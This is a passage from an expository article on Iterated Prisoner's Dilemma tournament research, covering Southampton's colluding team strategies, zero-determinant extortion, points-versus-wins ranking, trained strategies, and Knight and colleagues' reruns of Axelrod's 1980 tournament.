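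- A helper that met an outsider defected for the rest of the match.
- A leader that met an outsider cooperated twice and then, in the version that won, played Tit for Tat.

Slany and Kienreich give the results of the league without noise in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their best individual entry, Omega Tit for Tat, is a version of Tit for Tat that breaks cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with erratic opponents.

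| Place | Program | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim Trigger | 100,611 |
| 5 | Omega Tit for Tat | 100,604 |

The winner scored 16% more than the best outsider. Rogers and colleagues put their lead in the noisy contest at 13%. The lead came from the helpers, because Tit for Tat came only fourth without noise and sixth with noise when Rogers and colleagues tested it in a field of 18 ordinary strategies.

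The helpers also affected the order of the outsiders. About half the field defected against every stranger, which suited Grim Trigger because it stops cooperating after one defection. Omega Tit for Tat lost points by occasionally trying to restore cooperation, but finished only seven points behind Grim Trigger, which had played 0.92% more rounds on average. Slany and Kienreich calculate that their program, Omega Tit for Tat, would have come fourth with about 101,530 points if both had played the same number of rounds.

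### Recognising a team-mate through noise

A long opening sequence wastes rounds, but an outsider may play a short one by accident. If the team picks its two sequences at random from all those of length L, an outsider's opening matches neither with probability 1 − 2/2^L. Rogers and colleagues found that about seven moves worked best when there was no noise.

Noise creates a second problem, since two team-mates recognise each other only if both openings come out as intended. If each move misfires with probability e, two openings of L moves both come out correctly with probability (1 − e)^(2L). At 10% noise, team-mates using seven-move openings would recognise each other only 23% of the time.

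Rogers and colleagues solved this with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over unreliable channels. These codes add redundant moves so the receiver can work out the intended sequence despite a few errors.

| Opening, at 10% noise | Moves | Team-mates recognise each other | Outsider not mistaken for team-mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 3 | 53% | 75% |
| Hamming code, corrects one error | 7 | 72% | 88% |
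| BCH code, corrects three errors | 15 | 89% | 94% |

The team used the Hamming code in 2004. In a second contest in 2005, the organisers allowed each institution at most 20 programs. The team switched to the BCH code for that contest and won the noisy league by 5%. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise, using one leader and 20 helpers.

### How many helpers it takes

A team can win while making up far less than half the field. Rogers and colleagues added teams of different sizes to their 18 ordinary strategies and ran 200-round matches with 10% noise.

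| Team size | Leader's points per round | Best outsider's points per round | Tournaments won by a team member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.347 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.298 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.256 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.218 | 96% |

Each extra helper raised the scores of the leader and the other helpers and lowered those of the outsiders. If we ignore the opening signal, a leader earns 5 points a round from a helper, and an outsider earns about 1. Suppose helpers make up a share h of the field, and the best outsider scores d points a round more than the leader against everyone else. The leader finishes ahead if 4h exceeds (1 − h)d. If helpers are 5% of the field, they can make up for a deficit of about 0.21 points a round.

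By the same arithmetic, even the last-placed program in Axelrod's second tournament could have outscored Tit for Tat with enough helpers. It averaged about 220 points per match, while Tit for Tat averaged 434.7. If 23 helpers had joined the 63 entrants and served the last-placed program, it would have averaged about 363 points and Tit for Tat about 359.

Slany and Kienreich had also submitted a leader with more than 10,000 copies of a helper, but the organisers admitted only one copy. They estimate that 100 additional helpers would have given their leader 196,291 points, 43% more than the Southampton winner would then have scored.

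John Quiggin, commenting on a blog post about the result (Bertram, 2004, *Iterated PD*), questioned in what sense the team had won. Helpers usually score badly when there is no noise, so a team can have the top program and a poor average. But in the noisy tests by Rogers and colleagues, helpers cooperated with one another despite accidental defections, while the ordinary strategies often retaliated against each other repeatedly. The team of five averaged 2.349 points a round, more than any strategy outside the team.

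Other researchers had proposed repeating the round-robin and removing low scorers, so that a leader would lose its helpers. This failed in the noisy tests because the helpers were not the low scorers. When Rogers and colleagues removed the program with the lowest cumulative score after each round-robin, teams of three or more won every time. The five-member team's win rate fell to 55% under a harsher version that counted only the latest round-robin, and was 94% under evolutionary scoring.

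### Why collusion is hard to ban

A limit on entries works only if the organiser knows who is behind each one. Slany and Kienreich submitted a second group of entries under the invented name Constantin Ionescu, and the organisers apparently did not notice. One of these entries came fifth in the noise-free league in 2005.

Looking for suspicious play can flag programs that haven't colluded. In the 2005 contest, a program called APavlov won the league for single entries, 1.2% ahead of Omega Tit for Tat. Slany and Kienreich noticed that two of the lowest-scoring programs began cooperating unconditionally with APavlov after a certain opening, even though it kept defecting. This looked like collusion until they found that the same two programs did the same with Omega Tit for Tat, with which they had no arrangement. Both leading programs tried to restore cooperation after it broke down, and these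 attempts happened to trigger the unconditional cooperation.

Slany and Kienreich also argue that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of programs is colluding. The APavlov case is the more practical warning for organisers, because even with a full record of the moves they cannot tell what the programmers intended. Limiting the total weight of each party's entries is safer than trying to identify helpers, although organisers still need to know who the parties are. Ratings that ignore copies offer some protection, but a team can get around them by making its helpers slightly different.

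If one party can submit a large share of a tournament's programs, a high rank may reflect how many it entered. Organizers could let others recalculate the ranking without that party's entries by publishing the score for each pair of programs and who submitted each one.

### Extortion

The Southampton leader needed helpers that would let it exploit them. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a single player can similarly exploit an opponent that only tries to raise its own score. They called such strategies "zero-determinant" because the proof sets a determinant, a number calculated from a matrix, to zero.

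A zero-determinant strategy fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. An extortionate one enforces

own score − P = χ × (opponent's score − P),

where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. With a factor of 3, every point that the opponent gains above the mutual-defection payoff brings the extortioner three.

The strategy needs to remember only the previous round. Press and Dyson's example with a factor of 3 cooperates with the probabilities in the third column below. The last column shows that probability minus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, and the probability unchanged if it has just defected.

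| Previous round | (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) | Chance of cooperating next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long match, a player switches from defection to cooperation as often as it switches back, give or take one, so the changes in the last column must average zero. Each change is the number in the second column divided by 26, so the second column must average zero too, which is the extortion relation. The opponent can affect how often each outcome occurs, but the relation holds however the opponent plays.

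Against Always Cooperate, this strategy averages 3.73 points a round and its opponent 1.91. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. The opponent can't improve on 1.91, and if it always defects, both players end up with 1. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that improved their scores in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, averaging 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94.

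Tit for Tat is the case where χ equals 1. It makes the two players' long-run scores equal, but not necessarily high. Other zero-determinant strategies can set the opponent's score to any value between P and R.

The writer William Poundstone concluded that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all", reversing the usual lesson of Axelrod's tournaments. But Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained that people were hyping and misinterpreting Press and Dyson's result. Their proof concerned the relation between two players' scores, while a tournament ranking also depends on how large those scores are.

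### The 2012 tournament

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin tested zero-determinant strategies in a round-robin of 19 strategies modelled on Axelrod's. The field included Extort-2, with an extortion factor of 2, and a generous counterpart, ZDGTFT-2, which measures both scores from R instead of P and accepts a shortfall twice as large as its opponent's. The Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* notes that Stewart and Plotkin's paper leaves some details unclear, so reconstructions involve some guesswork.

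Dyson summarised the results in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge. ZDGTFT-2 scored high but won few matches, while Extort-2 did the opposite.

A field of five strategies can show why. The table gives long-run averages without noise, with every strategy except Always Defect opening by cooperating. Each average includes a match against a copy of the same strategy, and the last column ignores leads of a few points from the opening rounds.

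| Points per round earned by the row strategy | vs Always Cooperate | vs Tit for Tat | vs Always Defect | vs Extort-2 | vs ZDGTFT-2 | Average | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 | 1.67 | 3 | **2.29** | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.98 | **2** |
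| Extort-2 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.77 | **2** |

Extort-2 comes last overall even though it never loses a match. It profits from the two most forgiving strategies, but its matches against Tit for Tat, Always Defect and a copy of itself all settle into mutual defection, which pays each player 1. Tit for Tat keeps the two scores equal, while Extort-2 keeps its own surplus above 1 at double its opponent's. Both conditions can hold only if each player earns exactly 1.

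Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger tournament, with 204 strategies, and reported the same split between wins and points in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Extort-2 won 85% of its matches but came 200th on points, and Always Defect won 93% but came 203rd. ZDGTFT-2 came 31st and Tit for Tat 69th without winning a match. The top scorer won 23% of its matches. According to the paper, the best scorers cooperated with one another but behaved extortionately towards some of the weaker strategies.

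### When extortioners multiply

Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponent is a single player that adjusts its strategy. In the Edge discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected that evolution requires a population, in which a successful strategy increasingly meets its own copies. If two players each demand twice the other's surplus, neither gets any.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, give the example of a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points a round. It earns 2.45 against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, so it wins every match between them. But two copies of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift earn 3 points each when they play each other, while two copies of the zero-determinant strategy earn 2.

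| Points per round earned by the row strategy | vs zero-determinant | vs Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-determinant | 2 | 2.45 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2 | 3 |

Both strategies earn 2 against the zero-determinant player, so their scores can differ only in matches against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does better in those matches, so it takes over from any starting share. Simulations with 1,024 individuals gave much the same result.

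The zero-determinant strategy did better against a very forgiving strategy that usually cooperates. It earned 2.125 points, while two copies of the forgiving strategy earned 2.11 each when they played each other. Yet when Adami and Hintze started a population with the zero-determinant strategy and allowed mutation, the population evolved to play the forgiving one. Mutants of a zero-determinant strategy usually lose the exact probabilities that make it work.

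Adami and Hintze suggested that recognition could help these strategies survive, much as it had helped the Southampton team. If their example strategy could identify its own copies and cooperate with them, it would drive out Always Defect once it exceeded 20% of the population. They expected the advantage to be brief, because opponents could evolve to imitate the recognition signal.

*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) found that extortion did not last in reasonably large populations but could help cooperation get started. The scores above suggest how. A lone Always Cooperate player earns nothing among players that always defect, but extortioners score the same as those defectors and can spread among them by chance. Cooperators can then spread among the extortioners, because a lone cooperator earns 1.91 points a round against extortioners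 with a factor of 3, who earn only 1 from one another.

Extortioners could compete in very small populations, where outscoring a rival matters more. That fits the Moran results for ZD-Extort-4, which ranked far lower as an invader in larger populations. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin similarly found that generous strategies replaced extortionate ones in large populations.

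People do not always give in to extortion either. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous players did, because people refused to cooperate fully even though they lost points by doing so. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking when matches were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Under those conditions, more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Opponents have less reason to punish an extortioner when they know they cannot change its behaviour.

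### Axelrod's first field in a different format

Rapoport and colleagues asked how much Tit for Tat's first victory depended on the format. Using the published pair scores from Axelrod's first tournament, they divided the 15 programs into three groups of five. The highest scorer in each group advanced to a final round-robin, again decided on points. They calculated the result for all 756,756 ways of assigning the programs to a first, second and third group.

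| Program | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | **30.0%** |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Tit for Tat | **42.1%** | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of the finals it played. Groups of three instead of five gave largely similar results. Being nice was still an advantage in the new format, since the eight nice programs won 99.7% of the tournaments.

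But the margins in the finals were often tiny. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Stein and Rapoport's both gained from defecting at the end of the known 200 rounds. Each scored 600 points against Tit for Tat, which scored 595, but only 596 against its own copy. In a final between Tit for Tat, Nydegger's program and Stein and Rapoport's, the totals are 1,795, 1,795 and 1,796. A one-point lead counts as a tournament victory, so the percentages exaggerate the difference in how well these programs played. They do show that Tit for Tat's first place depended on opponents like the two kingmakers, which seldom reached the final.

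Rapoport and colleagues then ranked the same programs by matches won. Tit for Tat won none, because it can never outscore an opponent within a match. Scott Feld's program won the most, 12, but came 11th on points. The rank correlation between points and wins was −0.103, too close to zero to indicate any relationship among only 15 programs.

In the 2004 contest, programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points (a correlation of −0.45 across 223 programs). Rapoport and colleagues report this as highly significant, but their test treats the programs as independent, and half of them came from Southampton. Helpers that defect against every outsider win many matches and may earn few points, so they probably account for part of the correlation. The results for Extort-2 and Always Defect among 204 strategies suggest that the conflict between points and wins does not depend on such teams.

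### Different payoffs, different winners

The payoff values affect both criteria because they determine how much cooperation is worth compared with exploitation. Rapoport and colleagues cite Kretz's 2011 study, whose main result was that different strategies win under different payoffs. They also conjectured that Tit for Tat might not have won Axelrod's first tournament if T had been 200, R 1, P −1 and S −200. These values satisfy both conditions for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

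Tit for Tat would not have won with these payoffs. It never gets T more often than it gets S, so it can earn at most 1 point a round, or 3,000 points over 15 matches of 200 rounds. Grim Trigger, which James Friedman entered, would earn about 19,500 points from its match with Random, because it soon defects in every round and Random cooperates in half of them. It can lose at most 399 points in each of its other 14 matches, since it never cooperates again after getting S once. Its expected total is therefore at least 13,900.

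Cooperation earns so little in this version of the game that a single exploitable opponent matters more than the rest of the field. Tit for Tat does much better under the standard payoffs, because exploiting an opponent for a round earns only 2 points more than cooperating.

### Points or wins

Rapoport and colleagues defend counting wins by comparing tournaments with sport. Football leagues do not rank teams by total goals, and nobody ranks chess players by pieces captured. Rapoport and colleagues also argue that Axelrod never made clear what he meant by choosing "effectively", which could mean earning the most points, beating the opponent or earning the most points together with the opponent.

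The comparison with football fails if the payoffs represent what the players want. Football teams score goals to win matches, but players in the Prisoner's Dilemma want the points themselves. Counting wins removes the dilemma, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both draws and so count equally. It also ignores the margin of victory. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 11 matches in Axelrod's first tournament, eight of them by six points or fewer. Axelrod had told entrants to maximise their points, so ranking them by wins judges them on a different task.

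Total points is therefore the better criterion for a game that is not zero-sum. But this does not resolve the objections about format and payoffs, because Tit for Tat lost the two-stage tournaments on points. Scoring by points also does not protect a contest from collusion, since the Southampton team won on points.

Relative scores matter when players compete for a fixed prize. In a Moran process with two individuals, for example, the one that outscores the other is more likely to take over. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which extortion persisted when players earned a bonus for being more competitive. A tournament organiser should choose the criterion that matches the situation the tournament is meant to represent.

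Some strategies do well on both points and wins. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of deterministic strategies that base each move on the previous three rounds. A tiny fraction were "friendly rivals", which cooperate with their own copies but never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. One of them, CAPRI, also outcompeted other strategies in evolutionary simulations under a variety of conditions.

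## 2017 to 2025: Fields of 200 strategies and the rerun of Axelrod's second tournament

A field of hundreds of strategies makes a ranking less dependent on any one opponent. For a long time, building such a field meant coding other people's strategies from published descriptions, which were often incomplete. Most researchers instead tested a new strategy against a small, hand-picked group, and many then called it the best so far.

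### Strategies trained to win

Vincent Knight, a mathematician at Cardiff University, started Axelrod-Python in 2015 as an open-source library of strategies. According to Knight and colleagues, it now holds more than 250. Some come from research papers and earlier tournaments, and contributors invented others for the library.

In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used the library to train new strategies against more than 170 opponents. They started from general designs, such as lookup tables, neural networks and machines with several internal states, and used an algorithm to set the details. One of the resulting strategies, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, bases each move on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It uses a table that lists a response to each of the 64 possible combinations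 of those six moves.

An evolutionary algorithm filled in the table. It scored 40 candidate tables against the training opponents, kept the best ten, made altered and recombined copies of them, and repeated this for 500 generations.

Harper and colleagues then ran a round-robin of 176 strategies with 200-round matches, and repeated it 50,000 times. They left out strategies that exploited a known last round. Trained strategies took the first 11 places, and Tit for Tat never won. The ranking changed when each move had a 5% chance of being flipped.

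| Strategy | Place without noise | Points per round | Place with 5% noise | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.955 | below 15 | – |
| Evolved HMM 5 | 2 | 2.954 | 6 | 2.392 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 3 | 2.952 | 10 | 2.375 |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (trained with noise) | 5 | 2.919 | 3 | 2.515 |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (trained with noise) | 11 | 2.864 | 2 | 2.534 |
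| DBS (designed by people for noise) | 12 | 2.857 | 1 | 2.573 |
| Omega Tit for Tat | 15 | 2.841 | 8 | 2.387 |

The strategy that won without noise fell out of the top 15 when noise was added. Harper and colleagues suggest that a table covering only the last two rounds is poorly suited to handling accidental defections, because the same few moves may also be part of a deliberate test, an apology or a retaliation. DBS won at least three-quarters of the tournaments with 5% noise but did not win with 1% noise.

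The best trained strategies never defected first, and they cooperated with one another. They differed from Tit for Tat mainly in how they treated weak opponents. PSO Gambler Mem1, which came tenth, remembers only the previous round. If both players cooperated in that round, it always cooperates. It cooperates with probability 0.52 if only the opponent defected, and 0.12 if both did. If it defected and the opponent cooperated, it always defects again. When Harper and colleagues trained a strategy that also remembered only one round but made no random choices, training produced Grim Trigger.

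A strategy gains by continuing to defect when many of its opponents ignore its moves. The 176 entrants included five versions of Random and seven strategies that repeat a fixed cycle of moves. Against a version of Random that cooperates with probability p, constant defection earns 1 + 4p points a round and Tit for Tat earns 1 + 3p − p². Summed over these 12 opponents, constant defection earns about 10.2 points a round more than Tit for Tat. That raises a strategy's average over the whole field by almost 0.06 points a round, about half the gap between first place and 15th.

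### Familiar opponents

The trained strategies met mostly the same opponents in the tournament as in training, although most of the training used an earlier version of the library that lacked DBS and several other entrants. Their success shows that an algorithm can find very good responses to a known field, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would do against unfamiliar opponents. Harper and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

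One result does not depend on the library. Like Kretz, Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered every deterministic strategy with a given memory instead of choosing a field by hand. There are 1,024 ways to write a strategy that uses its own last move and the opponent's last two. The winner among them, Winner12, cooperates in the first two rounds and then plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, except that it keeps defecting if the opponent has defected twice in a row. That exception stops Always Defect from exploiting it every other round. Harper and colleagues' training algorithm found the same strategy within ten generations against a very different set of opponents.

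Small test fields remain common. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a strategy called MTBR partly against well-known strategies. MTBR copies the opponent's last move, except that it forgives a first-round defection if it cooperated itself, and it cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection. In 20-round matches against seven well-known strategies, it came second to a version of Tit for Tat whose punishments grow longer.

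MTBR did better under evolutionary scoring, where it took over a population that began with those seven strategies and eight zero-determinant ones. Su and colleagues also tested it against more than 10,000 randomly drawn strategies that remember only one round. This test excluded the more complicated strategies that lead the library's tournaments.

### Thousands of random fields

Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper varied the field and the rules together in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*. In each of 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from the library, along with a match length of up to 200 rounds, a noise level and a chance of stopping after each round. They then ran four tournaments with that field: one with a fixed length, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. The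 published version covers 45,600 tournaments, slightly fewer than the 2020 version.

They compared strategies by median normalised rank, which runs from 0 for first place to 1 for last. A median of 0.01 means a strategy finished in roughly the top 1% at least half the time. The main results include tournaments with noise or random endings only if the probability of each was at most 10%.

| Type of tournament | Number | First | Second | Third |
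|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 11,400 | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007) | Evolved FSM 16 (0.010) | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (0.011) |
| Fixed length with noise | 1,150 | DBS (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008) | Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (0.013) |
| Random ending | 1,134 | Evolved FSM 16 (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.013) | MEM2 (0.027) |
| Random ending with noise | 117 | Raider (0.022) | MEM2 (0.037) | Prober 3 (0.039) |

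A different strategy led each type of tournament. The paper takes DBS's median of 0 to mean that DBS won every noisy tournament it entered, but a median of 0 means only that it won at least half of them.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper conclude that no strategy did well everywhere, but Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 came close in their table. It finished second or fourth in all four tournament types, and its worst median was 0.048. In general, they found that strategies trained or designed for noise adapted best to other conditions.

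Strategies that rely on a known final round did well only when the length was fixed. BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, which defect in the last two rounds, reached the top 15 in both types of fixed-length tournament but in neither type with a random ending. Eugine_Nier's strategy, the runner-up in the LessWrong contest, also reached the top 15 only when the length was fixed, in the noisy tournaments.

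Strategies that defect more readily did better with random endings, but the study can't separate the effect of an unknown ending from the effect of short matches. In about half of the random-ending tournaments, the chance of stopping after each round was above 5%, so matches averaged fewer than 20 rounds, compared with a typical fixed length of about 100.

### Five revised properties

The study replaces Axelrod's four suggestions with five properties of successful strategies:

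1. Be nice when there is no noise or when matches are long.
2. Be quick to retaliate in short matches, and generous when there is noise.
3. Be a little envious.
4. Be clever.
5. Adapt to the environment, and in particular match the field's average cooperation rate.

The first two keep much of Axelrod's advice, while the third and fourth reverse his warnings against envy and cleverness. Complicated strategies led all four types of tournament, which is strong support for cleverness.

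The evidence for generosity under noise is more mixed. Strategies that forgave more often tended to rank lower, and this correlation was stronger with noise (0.34) than without it (0.23). Forgiveness looked less harmful under noise only after a regression controlled for the strategies' other behavior. But the winners of noisy tournaments forgave fairly often, which supports the advice to be generous, as do the earlier results for Generous Tit for Tat.

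Part of the case for envy is that strategies ranked higher the more closely their play resembled a zero-determinant strategy. But Tit for Tat is a zero-determinant strategy and never outscores its opponent, so a close resemblance need not indicate envy. Better evidence comes from the matches run by Harper and colleagues, in which the top strategies cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones.

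The fifth property comes from the winners' cooperation rates, which were typically close to the field's average in most types of tournament. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper suggest that this may explain Tit for Tat's early success, since copying the opponent should keep its cooperation rate near the average. The rerun of Axelrod's second tournament does not fit this explanation, because Tit for Tat cooperated in 92% of rounds while the field averaged 75%. Copying makes Tit for Tat cooperate about as often as its opponents cooperate with it, and they cooperated with it more than with one another.

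This advice would also be hard to follow during a tournament, because a strategy has no information about matches between other players. It is more useful to someone designing or training a strategy for a field they already know.

### The 1980 programs run again

Axelrod told Knight by email that he no longer had the code from his first tournament, but the programs from the second were online. Knight and colleagues restored all 63, which were written in Fortran. They changed only what modern software required and connected the original code to Axelrod-Python, so they did not have to reinterpret anyone's strategy. Axelrod's code for running the final tournament has not survived.

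Researchers reran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times with the same programs and the same five match lengths, so the results differed only because some programs make random choices. Tit for Tat came first in 63.2% of the reruns and Otto Borufsen's program in 31.4%. Seven other programs won the rest, including Robert Leyland's, which had come 49th in 1980. With different random numbers, Axelrod might well have announced Borufsen as the winner.

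Borufsen's program usually plays much like Tit for Tat, but also has rules for ending mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated and switches to defection if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative. Even with these additions, it finished behind Tit for Tat in Axelrod's cooperative field.

The rerun's ranking was close to the original. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, but most of those moved three places or fewer. The largest changes were Tester's rise from 46th to 36th and the fall of Danny Champion's program from second to 12th.

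Champion's program copies the opponent for a while and then becomes very forgiving. After round 25, it defects only if the opponent has just defected and has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and even then only with some probability. The restored code had a bug that kept it from resetting its count of the opponent's cooperative moves when a new match began, so moves from earlier matches could make the current opponent look more cooperative than it was.

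Knight and colleagues fixed the bug before their reruns. They could not tell whether it had affected the 1980 result, because the count would have started at zero if Axelrod ran each match separately. A version they wrote from Axelrod's description of the program also ranked much lower than second. The corrected program averaged 2.791 points a round, about 12 points per match below its 1980 score, so its original second place remains unexplained.

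### Up to four more entrants

Knight and colleagues also asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 library strategies that had not been in his tournament and tried adding every combination of one to four of them, which made 78,760,605 tournaments. They calculated all the results from one stored set of matches, in which they had played each match length 250 times.

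| Newcomers | Tournaments | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen wins | Another 1980 program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Tit for Tat has the highest average score in the original field, and averaging removes most of the luck. With one newcomer added, it lost first place in 32 of 209 cases and kept it in the other 85% or so. Knight and colleagues write that adding a newcomer substantially increases Tit for Tat's chance of winning. But the 85% should be compared with 100%, because Tit for Tat already led on average scores. It is not comparable with the 63.2% from the reruns, which measures how often Tit for Tat wins when the field stays the same and luck varies.

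Tit for Tat's average lead over Borufsen's program was 0.017 points a round, or about one point a round summed over all the opponents. A single newcomer can reverse the order only if Borufsen's program scores about one point a round more against it than Tit for Tat does, which was true of 31 newcomers. Two or three newcomers can make up that difference together, which may be why Tit for Tat's share falls to 61%. Knight and colleagues do not explain why it rises again with four newcomers. They tried every combination, so the rise is not due to sampling.

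The table also shows how the trained strategies did against unfamiliar opponents, which had not been tested before. None of the 209 newcomers won when it entered alone, not even the trained strategies that took the top places in the library's own tournaments. Those strategies had trained against few of Axelrod's 63 programs. Their success, like Tit for Tat's, depended on which strategies they played against.

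Tit for Tat lost first place when Knight and colleagues added the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, which brought the field to 73. The generous zero-determinant strategy ZDGTFT-2 won with 2.834 points a round, followed by Borufsen's program and Generous Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat came fourth with 2.812, even though the original entrants still made up 86% of the field.

### Noise and a field of 272

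Larger changes to the tournament pushed Tit for Tat much further down the rankings. Knight and colleagues reran the original field of 63 programs with 1% noise, then added all 209 from the library and tested the combined field at three noise levels.

| Field | Noise | Tit for Tat's place | Borufsen's place | Best 1980 program (place in 1980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 original programs | None | 1st | 2nd | Tit for Tat (1st): 1st |
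| 63 original programs | 1% | 28th | 8th | k65r (47th): 1st |
| 272 strategies | None | 57th | 16th | Borufsen (3rd): 16th |
| 272 strategies | 1% | 70th | 25th | k65r (47th): 5th |
| 272 strategies | 5% | 69th | 21st | k80r (36th): 3rd |

k65r and k80r are labels from the Fortran code. The top three programs in the noisy rerun of the original field had finished 47th, 43rd and 36th in 1980. Champion's program fell to 44th in the rerun.

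The three improved versions of Leslie Downing's program, which Tester had exploited in 1980, did much better. With 1% noise, they rose from 38th, 40th and 42nd to 6th, 7th and 10th. In the field of 272 without noise, they came 31st, 32nd and 36th, well ahead of Tit for Tat. One accidental defection probably affects them less than it affects a program that copies the last move, because they rely on running estimates. Their results further weaken Axelrod's warning against cleverness.

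Noise also lowered the average cooperation rate in the original field from 75% to 65%. The winner cooperated 61% of the time and Tit for Tat 70%. Knight and colleagues take this as support for cooperating slightly less than average when there is noise. Without noise, the winner of the 272-strategy tournament cooperated 76% of the time, compared with an average of 63%.

That winner was EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, and trained strategies took 11 of the top 15 places. Omega Tit for Tat rose from 12th in the library's own field to third when the 1980 programs were added. The trained strategies still did best against a field that included 63 programs from Axelrod's tournament, but the other 209 of the 272 entrants came from the library that had supplied their training opponents.

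In their paper, Knight and colleagues conclude from these experiments that Tit for Tat is remarkably robust as long as most of its opponents come from the original field. In the post announcing the paper, they stress how well that field suited Tit for Tat and write that generalising from it "is a mistake".

Tit for Tat stayed at or near the top when a few entrants changed, so its win in Axelrod's second tournament did not depend on one or two opponents, as its win in the first had. But it fell to 28th among the same programs with 1% noise, and it came 57th in the most varied field even without noise. The 1980 victory is therefore good evidence only about fields much like Axelrod's.

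### The first tournament rebuilt from descriptions

Because the code for the first tournament is lost, contributors to Axelrod-Python rebuilt its 15 programs from Axelrod's published descriptions. In the 500 repetitions reported in the blog post *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (Un peu de math, 2019), Bernard Grofman's program won with an average of 505 points per match, and Tit for Tat came eighth.

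Grofman's program cooperates in the first two rounds and copies the opponent for the next five. After that, it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise cooperates with probability 2/7.

The post suggests that the rebuilt programs may differ from the originals, or that Axelrod repeated his tournament too few times to average out luck. The first explanation is plausible because some of the program descriptions, including Graaskamp's, are vague. A small error in rebuilding either of the two kingmakers, Graaskamp's program and Downing's, could have changed the winner. Tit for Tat finished eighth, last of the nice programs, and it also ranks there in Axelrod's own table when the kingmakers are left out.

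Tit for Tat lost first place in the rebuilt tournament, but the same eight nice programs filled the top eight places in both versions. When the post applied the replicator rule to the new scores, all eight survived and cooperation rose towards 100%, so being nice was still an advantage in that field.

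## 2018 to 2025: Rating methods that resist duplicated and weak opponents

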